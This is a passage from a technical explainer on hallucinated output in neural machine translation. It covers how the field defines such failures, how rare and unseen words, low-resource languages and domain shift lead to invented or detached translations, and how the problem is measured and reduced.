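# Hallucinated output in neural machine translation: why models invent words for unseen inputs and how the failure is measured

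## How a neural translator writes, and what counts as a hallucination

Neural machine translation is automatic translation by a neural network trained on sentences paired with their translations. Such systems write fluently, but occasionally nothing in the source supports what they write. Researchers call this a hallucination. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example. The German input meant that one can detect something only through more rigorous inspections. The output was readable but unrelated English that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and ended by calling it "a privilege to fight". It came from a small model in an experiment with about 160,000 sentence pairs. The researchers had added mismatched pairs to the training data of four of the five models, so the example shows what a hallucination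 looks like but not how often one happens.

Hallucination in translation is judged against the source text, whereas in chatbots the word usually means a false statement about the world. Adding a true remark that is not in the source therefore counts as a hallucination, and faithfully translating a false sentence does not. Hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarising or question answering, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) suggests this may be because translation is a more closed-ended task.

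### From source sentence to translation

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to split the sentence into tokens, the units of a model's input and output. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word (a subword). Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words are split into several, so a limited list of tokens can spell a very large number of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design that soon became standard in translation, and used one shared list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German.

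Each token on the list has an embedding, a row of numbers that the network adjusts during training (512 numbers in the base version of the Transformer). Words used in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016), in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, count this as a major advantage, because what the network learns about "dog" also helps it translate "cat".

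The Transformer is an encoder-decoder model, in which one network reads the source and another writes the translation. The encoder adds a pattern of numbers marking position to each source token's embedding, then passes the results through six layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes some information from all the other tokens into each token's numbers. The encoder can therefore give the German word "Bank", which can mean "bench" or "bank", different numbers in a sentence about parks than in one about loans.

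The decoder works from left to right, one token at a time. Its six layers apply self-attention to the tokens it has already written, and they also contain cross-attention, the link to the source. For the position it is about to fill, the decoder computes a query, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with a key for each source token. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that source token gets. The decoder then takes in an average of the source tokens' values (a further list of numbers for each token) according to those weights. In symbols,

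$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A survey of the field, Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, shows such weights for the sentence "history is a great teacher" on its way into German. When the decoder writes "ist", it puts a high weight on "is", although nobody had trained the system explicitly to match up words.

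A final layer gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole translation y, given a source x, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the tokens before it, and T is the length of the translation. Each token depends on both the source and the tokens already written, but the formula does not specify how much each one influences the choice. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) includes an example in which the German source invited guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view, and the translation was "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Once a decoder has written "The staff were very", the word "friendly" is a likely continuation in English whatever the German sentence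 contains.

Training raises the probability that the network gives to human translations. For each sentence pair, the training program adds up −log p(y_t | y_<t, x) over the tokens of the human translation and changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the sum. Vaswani and colleagues used about 4.5 million English–German pairs. The sum has no separate term for whether the source supports a word, so the network has to learn that from the pairs.

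A large language model (LLM) prompted to translate usually has no separate encoder. The prompt contains both the instruction and the source sentence, and the same formula applies, with x now standing for the whole prompt.

The formula only scores a given translation, so the program still needs a way to find a good one. It can't try them all. Stahlberg points out that with a list of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and can't undo an early mistake. Beam search keeps a few unfinished translations at each step. With a beam of two, the program extends both fragments by every possible next token, keeps the two most probable results, and repeats until the best one ends in a special end-of-sentence token. This often finds a more probable translation than greedy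 decoding does, but it isn't guaranteed to. A translation the model rates as more probable also isn't necessarily more faithful to the source.

### BLEU and chrF

Much of the evidence on translation systems consists of scores that measure how much the output overlaps with a reference, which is a human translation. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU, which measures how many of the words and short word sequences in the machine's output, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference. It pools the counts over a whole test set and penalizes output that is shorter than the reference. The larger model of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 from English into German, on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

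The chrF score compares short sequences of characters instead of words, so a word with the wrong ending still earns some credit. It accounts for both how much of the output appears in the reference and how much of the reference appears in the output. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a common variant of chrF more suitable than BLEU for judging single sentences.

Neither score uses the source sentence. A detached translation shares almost no words with the reference and scores close to zero, but a twenty-word translation with one wrong name can still match the reference in the other nineteen words. Averaging over a test set hides even detached translations when there are few of them. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites work in which hallucinations did not affect BLEU at all.

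### The name and the kinds

Before the term "hallucination" was in use, early comparisons with statistical systems, which neural ones later replaced, had already found that neural translators tend to sacrifice adequacy (keeping the meaning of the source) for fluency. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which later papers cite as Lee et al., introduced the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". The researchers triggered these translations by making small changes to the input.

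Raunak and colleagues divided hallucinations into two kinds, and most later work starts from this division. A hallucination under perturbation appears only after a small change to the input, such as one inserted word. A natural hallucination appears on an unaltered input. Natural hallucinations can be detached, like the line about blood and history, or oscillatory, which means that an inadequate output repeats words or phrases. In their example of oscillation, the model translated a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas into a sentence about "the us", which "has been in the past two decades" and, a little later, "has been in the united states".

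Guerreiro and colleagues then found that many fluent hallucinations keep some connection to the source, and they split detached output by degree. A fully detached hallucination has no relation to the source, as in the friendly staff example. A strongly detached one keeps a small part of it. For example, a complaint that bus and underground tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm, became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm near the train station. Professional translators reviewed 3,415 German–English outputs and marked 118 as fully detached, 90 as strongly detached and 86 as oscillatory. Strongly detached outputs were a substantial share of the hallucinations, but the researchers had picked most of the 3,415 outputs because they looked suspicious, so the counts don't show how common each type is in everyday use.

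### Disputed borders

Researchers have at times classed several other errors as hallucinations, although none of them has to contain invented content. A system may leave out part of the source, mistranslate a word, write in the wrong language, or copy the source without translating it.

The two most explicit attempts to define a hallucination set different boundaries. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) asked the annotators of *HalOmi*, a collection of hand-labelled translations in 18 directions, three questions about a wrong word in the output. Does any source word fall into the same category of meaning? Does any source word have a semantic connection with it? Can the annotator think of a reasonable theory of how a source word led to it? If the answer to all three is "no", the word is a hallucination. Otherwise it is a mistranslation.

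Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, count any output that the source does not support as a hallucination, even a single word. In their example, a Chinese sentence is about Mike going to the bookstore, but in the translation "Jerry" goes there "happily". They call "Jerry" an intrinsic hallucination because it distorts information in the source, and "happily" an extrinsic one because it adds information. Under the questions of Dale and colleagues, "Jerry" would be only a mistranslation, since both words are men's names.

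| | One wrong name in a sound sentence | Missing content | Untranslated copy or wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Outside the definition | Hallucination, if the output breaks off abruptly | Hallucination, if the output stays mostly in the source language |
| Raunak and colleagues | Separate error | Separate error | Separate error (copying) |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Separate error | Separate error | No category of its own |
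| Dale and colleagues | Mistranslation | Omission, with its own label | Incomprehensible, not in the data |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hallucination | No label | No category of its own |

Authors also differ on whether a hallucination has to be fluent. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift* (2020), Wang and Sennrich describe hallucinations as translations that may be fluent but are completely unrelated to the input, and find them particularly problematic because they mislead. Raunak and colleagues include any severely inadequate translation, "fluent or otherwise". Dale and colleagues removed garbled text from their data because readers can see that it is broken, so it does not win undeserved trust, and because it can be recognised without the source, whereas a hallucination can be detected only by comparing the two texts. This reasoning is sensible if the worry is about misleading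 readers, but it would also exclude many oscillatory outputs, which the usual taxonomies count as hallucinations even though their repetitions are often easy to see.

Definitions also differ on how much of the output must be wrong. The 2018 definition required the whole output to be disconnected from the source, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* found that most papers still agreed. Dale and colleagues instead grade hallucinations as word-level (one or two hallucinated words), partial (three or more) or full (at most a word or two intact). Newer work mostly counts partial hallucinations too. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) refers to fluent output "partially or entirely unrelated to the source", and Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, extend the categories for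 LLMs to cover as little as a couple of invented words.

Annotators agree less on which words are hallucinated than on whether a sentence contains a hallucination. Zhou and colleagues had three bilingual annotators label the same translations and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.67 for sentences and about 0.56 for words. Some of the texts were patents, whose vocabulary the annotators did not always understand, and the researchers suspect that ungrammatical translations were also hard to tell from invented ones. There is no score at which an error becomes a hallucination, so two studies that report a "hallucination rate" may have counted quite different things.

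### The substituted word and the detached sentence

The dispute matters most for an ordinary kind of error. Arthur and colleagues gave an English–Japanese system the sentence "I come from Tunisia", and the Japanese output meant "I'm from Norway". They trace such errors to the embeddings. Similar embeddings let the model use evidence about one word to help translate another, but they also make it easy for the model to replace a rare word with one that sounds natural in its place. This error is a substituted word, meaning a fluent but wrong word in place of one the model does not know, in a sentence that otherwise follows the source.

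Arthur and colleagues call it a mistranslation. Applying the questions of Dale and colleagues leads to the same answer, because Tunisia and Norway are both countries. Guerreiro and colleagues would agree, because a wrong name is a failed attempt to translate something in the source and no sign of detachment from it. In their data, detection methods also flagged hallucinations and other translation errors in clearly different patterns, so there are good reasons to study the two failures separately.

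The substituted word seems to be an invention, since nothing in "I come from Tunisia" supports Norway. It counts as a hallucination if the term means translated text that the source does not support, as it does for Zhou and colleagues. A detached sentence is a hallucination under every definition, even the strictest. But the smaller failure may well be more dangerous for a reader who doesn't know the source language, because it is harder to notice. A traveller from Norway raises no suspicion, while a line about blood and the wheel of history looks out of place in a text about inspections.

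## What happens when the model meets a word it does not know

Early neural translators worked with a fixed list of whole words, usually 30,000 to 50,000. By comparison, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, counted about 1.75 million distinct words among the roughly 100 million in the German half of their training data. The software replaced every word outside the list with one symbol, usually written UNK. The surname Mirzayeva, the Norwegian fish dish rakfisk and the adjective "asinine" all became the same symbol with the same embedding, so the network could only infer each one from the rest of the sentence. The decoder could also output UNK, which looks bad in a translation but shows the reader that something is missing. Some systems then replaced the symbol with a dictionary translation or a copy of the source word.

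### Splitting the word into pieces

Sennrich and colleagues removed nearly all the unknown symbols by letting the network read and write pieces of words. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and a marker for the end of a word. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol. After tens of thousands of merges, the most common words have become single symbols.

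In the paper's toy example the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the program learns four merges. Suppose a user then types "lower", which was not among them. The program applies the merges in the order it learned them:

| Merge | "lower" after the merge |
|---|---|
| none yet | l o w e r · |
| r + · | l o w e r· |
| l + o | lo w e r· |
| lo + w | low e r· |
| e + r· | low er· |

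A network that has never seen "lower" may still know its two pieces, "low" from "low" and "lowest", and "er" from "newer" and "wider". If it has learned what each piece contributes, it has a fair chance of translating the whole word. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare German words and judged that most could be translated piece by piece. The largest groups were 56 compounds and 21 names.

The same procedure splits "asinine" into "as", "in" and "ine", which are all common pieces but unrelated to the word's meaning, "stupid". The system translated "asinine situation" as "Asinin-Situation", which looks like a German loanword but isn't one. The reference translation is "dumme Situation". A network that can build words from pieces can also produce words that don't exist. When the best of these systems wrote a German word that did not occur in its training text, the word matched the reference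 38.6% of the time. Some of the rest were presumably acceptable alternatives, since German allows many compounds, but many could have been invented.

Splitting a word into pieces can make a translation error harder to see. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested the German verb "einkesselte", from a sentence in which police closed in on a man. A German speaker could work out its meaning from "Kessel", a cauldron, and the idea of enclosing someone in one. Byte pair encoding splits words by frequency, not meaning, and it produced "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te", breaking "Kessel" in two. The neural system wrote that police "stabbed" the man. An older statistical system left "einkesselte" untranslated in the English sentence, which made the failure obvious.

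### How often the pieces are enough

Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a statistical translation system on 64,379 German words, sorted by how often each occurred in the training text. For each word, they used an alignment program to find the matching words in the output, then checked whether those words also appeared in the reference translation. The neural system, an older design than the Transformer, scored 70.3% overall and the statistical system 70.1%. On words absent from the training text, the neural system scored 60.1% and the statistical system 53.2%. Both did worst on words that occurred exactly once in training, scoring 52.2% and 48.6% respectively.

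Words seen once in training were translated less accurately than words never seen, which may be partly due to the kinds of words in each group. In a sample of 100 unseen words, 40 were names and 12 were numbers, which a system can often copy unchanged, whereas a sample of words seen once contained only 4 numbers. Verbs and adjectives, which change their endings, were harder to translate than nouns at most frequencies. The method also penalizes a correct synonym if the reference uses another word.

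Araabi, Monz and Niculae (2022), in *How Effective is Byte Pair Encoding for Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, sampled 400 unseen words each from German, Russian and Romanian and manually judged how Transformers translated them into English. Roughly 60% of the translations were correct, close to the earlier figure. Names were translated correctly most often, and unfamiliar inflected forms of known words least often. Only 56% of German compounds were translated correctly, even though splitting should be ideal for them.

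Araabi and colleagues also checked which parts of an unseen word were new. For German words that split into three pieces, the training text contained all the individual pieces and 72% of the neighbouring pairs, but only 0.5% of the full triples. BLEU hardly reflects whether the whole word appeared in training. When the researchers removed words from the Romanian training data to raise the share of unseen words in the test to 32%, a system that split words finely kept a score very close to its original one.

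### Why rare tokens get poor embeddings

When a token is itself rare, the problem starts with its embedding. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) examined the embeddings of a Transformer trained for English–German translation and of word2vec, an earlier program that learns embeddings from plain text. They labelled the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as popular and the rest as rare, then looked up the nearest neighbours of sampled words. Popular words had sensible neighbours, but more than 90% of a rare word's neighbours were other rare words, mostly unrelated in meaning. In word2vec, the neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away.

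In Gong and colleagues' explanation, every embedding starts near zero with small random values, and training moves it mainly when its word appears. A popular word's embedding moved about twice as far during training as a rare one's, so the rare words stay bunched near the starting point. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports this account, though only with a few example words. It changed how training updates the embeddings of rare tokens, and their neighbours became related in meaning.

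Sennrich and colleagues found a related effect in one of their translation systems, which was less accurate on rare words with their own embeddings than on even rarer words built from shared pieces. The system kept the 500,000 most frequent German words whole and split only the rest into pieces. Its accuracy fell steadily as words became rarer, down to words that occurred about twice in the training data, then recovered for the even rarer words that it split.

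Poor embeddings do not explain every failure, however. Araabi and colleagues found that the pieces of correctly and incorrectly translated unseen words did not differ significantly in how often they appeared in training. Cross-attention was stronger for the words that were translated correctly. If a mistranslated word's pieces are all common, as in "asinine", the difficulty is in combining them.

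### Knowing the kind of thing but not which thing

A translation model can also fail to learn a word's meaning when the word appears thousands of times in its training data. This happens with low-resource languages, which may have plenty of ordinary text but no translations. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, Bapna and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on about 1,000 languages. The model learned to translate using the languages that had translated text. For the others, its training consisted mostly of restoring hidden parts of sentences.

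Training a network to fill gaps in text teaches it where a word can occur. The Akan word for "lion" appears near words for hunting, danger and strength, so its embedding ends up close to those of other large animals. But the word for "hyena" appears in similar places, and nothing in the training data pairs either word with its English equivalent. When the decoder has to produce an English noun, the embedding is good evidence that the noun should be an animal but weak evidence of which one.

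One reference sentence in Bapna and colleagues' test translations was "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger." The model translated the Akan version as the hyena being hotter than the elephant. In the translation from Fulfulde, a rabbit was stronger than a squirrel, and in the one from Manipuri, a snake was stronger than a crocodile. The translation from Dhivehi kept the lion but compared it with "a miniature crocodile". The one from Dogri kept a comparison but lost the animals, and seizures became more severe than epilepsy. The model made similar errors with colours. In five translations of a sentence listing red, orange and yellow, "red" was always right and "orange" was always wrong, unless "saffron" counts as correct.

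For about a quarter of the languages, the model translated "English Language" as the name of the language it was translating into. The Tsonga output, for example, meant "the Tsonga language", because in Tsonga text the word for "language" is usually followed by "Tsonga". Bapna and colleagues compare the problem to Etruscan, which survives in some 13,000 inscriptions with almost no translations. Scholars have worked out most of the numerals from one to ten by studying how the inscriptions use them, but still cannot agree on which of two words means four and which means six.

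These errors become more common as words get rarer. Bapna and colleagues counted how many words in each reference translation also appeared in the model's output, grouping the words by their frequency in English. When translating from Fulfulde, the model produced 66% of the reference words that were among the 125 most common in English, mostly words like "the" and "of". It produced 41% of those in the next group and 26% of those ranked between 2,000 and 8,000. But when it translated from Ilocano, the rate stayed near 40% in every group.

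The model performed worse without context. When given single words to translate, a version with extra training on 30 languages often returned the same output for different inputs (26% of outputs from English and 21% into English). It also copied 62% of the words unchanged when translating into English. The model receives no label for the source language, so it has to infer both the language and the meaning from one word.

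Jones, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *BILEX RX*, explain these failures in the same way and argue that they are in one sense the easiest to fix, since a student with a pocket dictionary would avoid many of them. One of their examples comes from Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. The reference translation is "the conductor is the driver and the engineer keeps it going", but the model produced "The rock badger is the astronaut, and the nuclear physicist makes him the astronaut."

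### One word or the whole sentence

The Ewe translation is hard to classify. Its grammar follows the source quite closely, and two of the three wrong nouns are at least occupations. Judged noun by noun, its errors are word substitutions. But a reader could learn nothing about a train from it, so in practice it is as useless as a detached hallucination.

With more training data, one unseen word usually harms the translation much less. Araabi and colleagues took human ratings, from 0 to 100, of two systems from a 2019 competition and grouped the sentences by how many words were missing from the training data. The table gives the median rating.

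| Unseen words in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 92 | 90 | 80 | 62 |
| Kazakh to English | 78 | 74 | 70 | 69 |

A single unseen word lowered the score by two points in Russian and four in Kazakh, far less than losing the whole sentence would. Three or more lowered it by thirty points in Russian, but sentences with several unseen words tend to be longer and harder in other ways, so the words themselves may not account for the whole drop. A median also doesn't capture the occasional sentence that collapses completely.

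Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) showed in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* that translations can collapse when the model meets an unknown word. They studied a Romanian–English Transformer trained on noisy data. Sentences containing at least one unknown token had the lowest quality ratings. To test whether the token was a cause, they chose 200 sentences that the model had translated well and inserted an unknown token at different positions. They then used BLEU to measure how much the new translation overlapped with the old one. For comparison, they inserted a very common Romanian token, "e", in the same places.

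Tang and colleagues added either an unknown token or a common one to source sentences, leaving every original word there to translate. In one model, the unknown token lowered BLEU to about 30 at the worst positions, and the damage was greatest near the start of the sentence. The common token did far less damage. In an Estonian–English model given the same treatment, BLEU never fell below about 50. An unknown token can disrupt much more than its own place in the sentence, but how much depends heavily on the model. An average BLEU of 30 could mean that every translation was partly damaged or that some were ruined and others were intact, and the researchers did not have people label the altered outputs as hallucinations.

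This experiment is also harsher than meeting an ordinary rare word. A subword model can build almost any word from smaller pieces, so its unknown tokens are mostly characters missing from its vocabulary. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the source sentence is about a journalist who founded a periodical, and the unknown token is an opening quotation mark, but the translation is about a subparagraph of an EU directive.

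A model is more likely to mistranslate a sentence completely when the whole text is of an unfamiliar kind than when one word is unknown, because many words are then new or used in new ways. Koehn and Knowles gave the German for "Look around you" to systems trained on different collections. The system trained only on translations of the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software texts translated it as "Switches to paused".

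Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, changed the type of text being translated to find where in the network the fault arises. They gave 7,883 sentences from TED talks to an English–German Transformer trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs, and picked out 652 outputs that shared almost nothing with the reference translations. They then froze the network and trained a probe, a small extra layer, to predict the correct German words from the numbers at a given point inside the network.

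On the encoder's embeddings, before any further processing, the probe was right 39.0% of the time over all the TED sentences but only 28.6% of the time for the hallucinated ones. After all six encoder layers, it was right 43.4% and 31.5% of the time, so most of the gap was present from the start. This probe used the network's own cross-attention to match source positions to German words. When the probe did not use cross-attention, the gap grew from layer to layer, from 7.3 to 17.5 points on a single-word version of BLEU. Yan and colleagues infer that cross-attention normally repairs some of the encoder's errors.

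They removed one decoder component at a time. Removing cross-attention from the fifth of the six layers shrank the accuracy gap between all sentences and hallucinated ones from 11.3 points to 1.8. Removing self-attention from the same layer left the gap at 11.6. They conclude that hallucination affects cross-attention more than any other decoder component. But removing cross-attention also cut accuracy over all sentences from 59.0% to 23.3%, which leaves less room for a gap and weakens the evidence.

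The results fit the idea that hallucinations begin with poorly learned words, but they do not prove it. Yan and colleagues did not check how many of the 652 sentences contained rare words. They also selected the sentences because the output failed to match the reference, so a probe would be expected to have trouble predicting reference words from them. Over all the TED sentences, the probe did slightly better on the embeddings than on the network's usual kind of text, so unfamiliar text did not in itself cause the trouble.

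### Rare words in large language models

LLMs also process text as subwords, but they are trained on far more of it. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated Koehn and Knowles's test with Llama 2 (2023). The study trained the 7-billion-parameter version further on 100,000 German–English pairs and compared it with an encoder-decoder model trained on 10 million pairs. The LLM was more accurate on common words but less accurate on words that occurred three or four times, at 35.3% against 42.0% for the encoder-decoder model. It also left out 13.5% of these rarer words, against 8.7%. On unseen words the two were nearly level, at 48.8% and 50.2%.

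The researchers also report that a larger Llama 2 did worse on rare words, and conclude that stronger models struggle more. That conclusion is too strong, because the rarest groups contained between 11 and 80 words each and the larger model had received only a tenth as many translated pairs.

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and measured how much of each model's vocabulary, its list of tokens, each language uses. For 3,000 Arabic sentences, one Qwen3 model used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low shares in nearly all the models, and translations involving them were worse. Across language pairs, this share correlated with COMET, a quality score computed by a trained network, at between 0.47 and 0.72 for every system except DeepSeek-V3.2 in its chat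 mode.

When a language has a low share, all its words must be made from a small stock of pieces, so each piece carries less information about the word it belongs to. But the programs that make token lists give more tokens to languages with more text, and Qian and Scherrer use the measure as a stand-in for how much of a language was in the model's training data. The correlation could therefore reflect bad splitting or a lack of data, and it concerns quality in general, not hallucination specifically.

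The problem seems to be smaller for specialised words in well-resourced languages. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) asked LLMs for French equivalents of English technical terms such as "mineral assemblage". Absurd answers were rare, and even wrong answers could point a translator towards the right search.

The best evidence on whether rare words make recent LLMs mistranslate a single word or a whole passage comes from translations of ancient medical texts. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by the Greek physician Galen. Ten came from a theoretical work with two existing English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes with none. Specialists marked every error and deducted points from 100 according to the error's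 severity and the passage's length.

The theoretical work averaged 95.2 and the recipes 79.9. Two recipe passages packed with rare terms, where the translations failed badly, accounted for almost all of the gap. The other eight scored within 4 points of the theoretical work, so those two averaged roughly 35 or less. The rarity of a passage's terms correlated with its score at −0.97, though two extreme passages can produce most of a correlation like that. As with the Russian sentences, a few rare words did limited harm, but the translation failed when many appeared close together. Zainaldin and colleagues did not count hallucinations separately, because Galen often needs so much interpretation that even a specialist has no practical way to tell an invented rendering from a misreading.

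## When the decoder stops following the source

A decoder can stop following the source immediately after a word it has translated correctly. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English Transformer on medical texts and gave it a sentence about trade that put Turkey's production at 1.3% of Chinese production. The model translated "Chinese" correctly but then added words with no basis in the German, giving production as 1.3% "of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers grow proteins in these cells, so "hamster" is a likely word after "Chinese" in medical English.

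Normally the source and the tokens already written make the same next word likely. If the source is unfamiliar, it may not make any word especially likely, in which case the tokens already written determine the choice. The new word then influences the next one. The same system translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", and added a cross-reference to section 5.2. One wrong word at the start may have been enough to cause this, because the rest is routine wording in a drug leaflet.

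Ordinary training does little to prepare a decoder for its own mistakes. During training, the decoder predicts the next word of a human translation given the earlier words of that translation, so it only ever continues a correct beginning. In use, it continues its own output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Because the earlier words were always right in training, the decoder may learn to rely on them too much.

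### Text from an unfamiliar domain

A text's domain is its subject and style, and domain shift occurs when a system translates text from a different domain than its training data. Müller and colleagues trained a neural system on 1.1 million medical sentence pairs and tested it on medical text, software texts, EU law, the Koran and film subtitles. It scored 61.5 BLEU on medical text but averaged 11.7 on the other four domains. An older statistical system scored 58.4 on medical text and averaged 11.8 on the others.

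Systems with similar scores outside medicine failed in very different ways. One of the researchers rated 100 outputs per domain without knowing which system had produced them, and judged their fluency without seeing the source. An output counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

| Share of hallucinations | Medical text | Other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
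| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human translations | 2% | 2% |

The statistical system's bad translations were usually ungrammatical. On the Koran, only 2% of its outputs were fluent, compared with 36% for the neural system. Statistical decoding implicitly makes the output cover the whole source sentence, but a neural decoder has no such mechanism.

Unknown words explain only part of this. They made up between 18% and 20% of the words in the software, Koran and subtitle tests, but the neural system scored 17.1 BLEU on software and only 1.1 and 3.4 on the other two. The researchers also trained a system on all five domains to check whether the test texts were hard to translate. It scored 44.7 on software and 62.3 on law, so those texts are not especially hard. It scored only 15.9 on the Koran and 18.5 on subtitles, which suggests that these texts may be harder to translate.

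Of the remedies tested, reconstruction, which trains the network to recover the source sentence from its own translation, reduced hallucinations the most. On text outside medicine, it cut the share of hallucinated translations from 35% to 29% but made the output somewhat less fluent. With 400 rated outputs per system, part of that drop could be due to chance.

### Training on the model's own translations

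Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same German–English collections to test whether exposure bias caused hallucinations. For each sentence from the four unfamiliar domains, they had the decoder score the reference translation and a distractor, which was a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They then averaged the probability that the model gave to the tokens at each position.

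The model gave the reference a clearly higher probability than the distractors only at the first few positions. After that, the distractors' tokens were about as probable as the reference's, although they had nothing to do with the source. A decoder that starts a medical sentence by mistake can therefore finish it with almost no loss of probability. On medical input, the gap at the start was much larger, so the decoder was less likely to begin a sentence unrelated to the source.

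Minimum risk training addresses exposure bias by having the network learn from translations it has written itself. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) adapted the method from statistical systems. It minimises the expected penalty, or risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, D is the set of training pairs, and 𝒴(x) is the set of all possible translations of the source x. The penalty Δ compares a candidate ỹ with the human translation y. Wang and Sennrich used one minus a sentence-level version of BLEU, so the penalty is 0 for a perfect match and nearly 1 for a candidate with almost no overlap.

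Suppose the model gives a sentence unrelated to the source a probability of 0.6 and a fair translation 0.4, with penalties of 0.9 and 0.3. The risk is the average penalty weighted by probability, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Swapping the two probabilities would lower it to 0.54, so training shifts probability towards the fair translation. In practice, the risk can't be summed over all possible translations, so Wang and Sennrich sampled four per sentence, raised each one's probability to a small power α, and rescaled the results to add up to one. With α at 0.005, the weights are much more equal than the original probabilities.

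They first trained their models in the usual way, then continued with minimum risk training. Two people fluent in both languages rated the outputs. The table gives the share of translations outside the medical domain that were hallucinated, with BLEU in brackets.

| Beam size | Ordinary training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% (10.6) | 24% (11.3) |
| 4 | 33% (11.2) | 26% (12.0) |
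| 50 | 39% (9.4) | 32% (10.9) |

On medical text, the ordinary model hallucinated in only 1% of outputs, and minimum risk training barely changed BLEU. The reduction at beam size 4 is based on 500 outputs per system and is statistically significant. The other rows are based on 200 each, so the three-point difference at beam size 1 is weak evidence.

A wider beam search produced more hallucinations, which fits the distractor test. A wide beam keeps more poor beginnings through the first few steps, and later tokens lower their scores very little, so a sentence detached from the source can end up with the highest total score. For the ordinary model, increasing the beam from 1 to 4 raised both BLEU and hallucinations, so choosing between those sizes by BLEU alone would have meant picking the one with more hallucinations.

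One test sentence from the Koran warns against listening to those who deny the truth, the "Ableugner". The ordinary model's translation was "Do not drive or use machines." After minimum risk training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner." The raters found the second translation less fluent, but Wang and Sennrich prefer it because it at least reproduces part of the source word. It is also easier to recognise as a failure.

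### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) presents a way to measure directly how much a model relies on the source, which Wang and Sennrich did not do. The method calculates the source contribution, which is the share of a prediction that comes from the source sentence. The rest comes from the prefix, the words already written.

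Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the token that the decoder rates highest and treats it as a total of 1. It then works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share of the total to the units that fed into it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=v_{ij}R_j,\qquad \sum_i v_{ij}=1$$

R_j is the share that has reached unit j, and v_ij is the fraction that unit j passes back to unit i. The fraction depends on how much unit i contributed to unit j's value, and the version that Voita and colleagues chose counts only positive contributions. Because the fractions add up to one, the total stays the same. Part of it crosses from the decoder into the encoder and ends at the source tokens, and the rest ends at the prefix tokens. For the prediction at every position t,

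$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{target})=1$$

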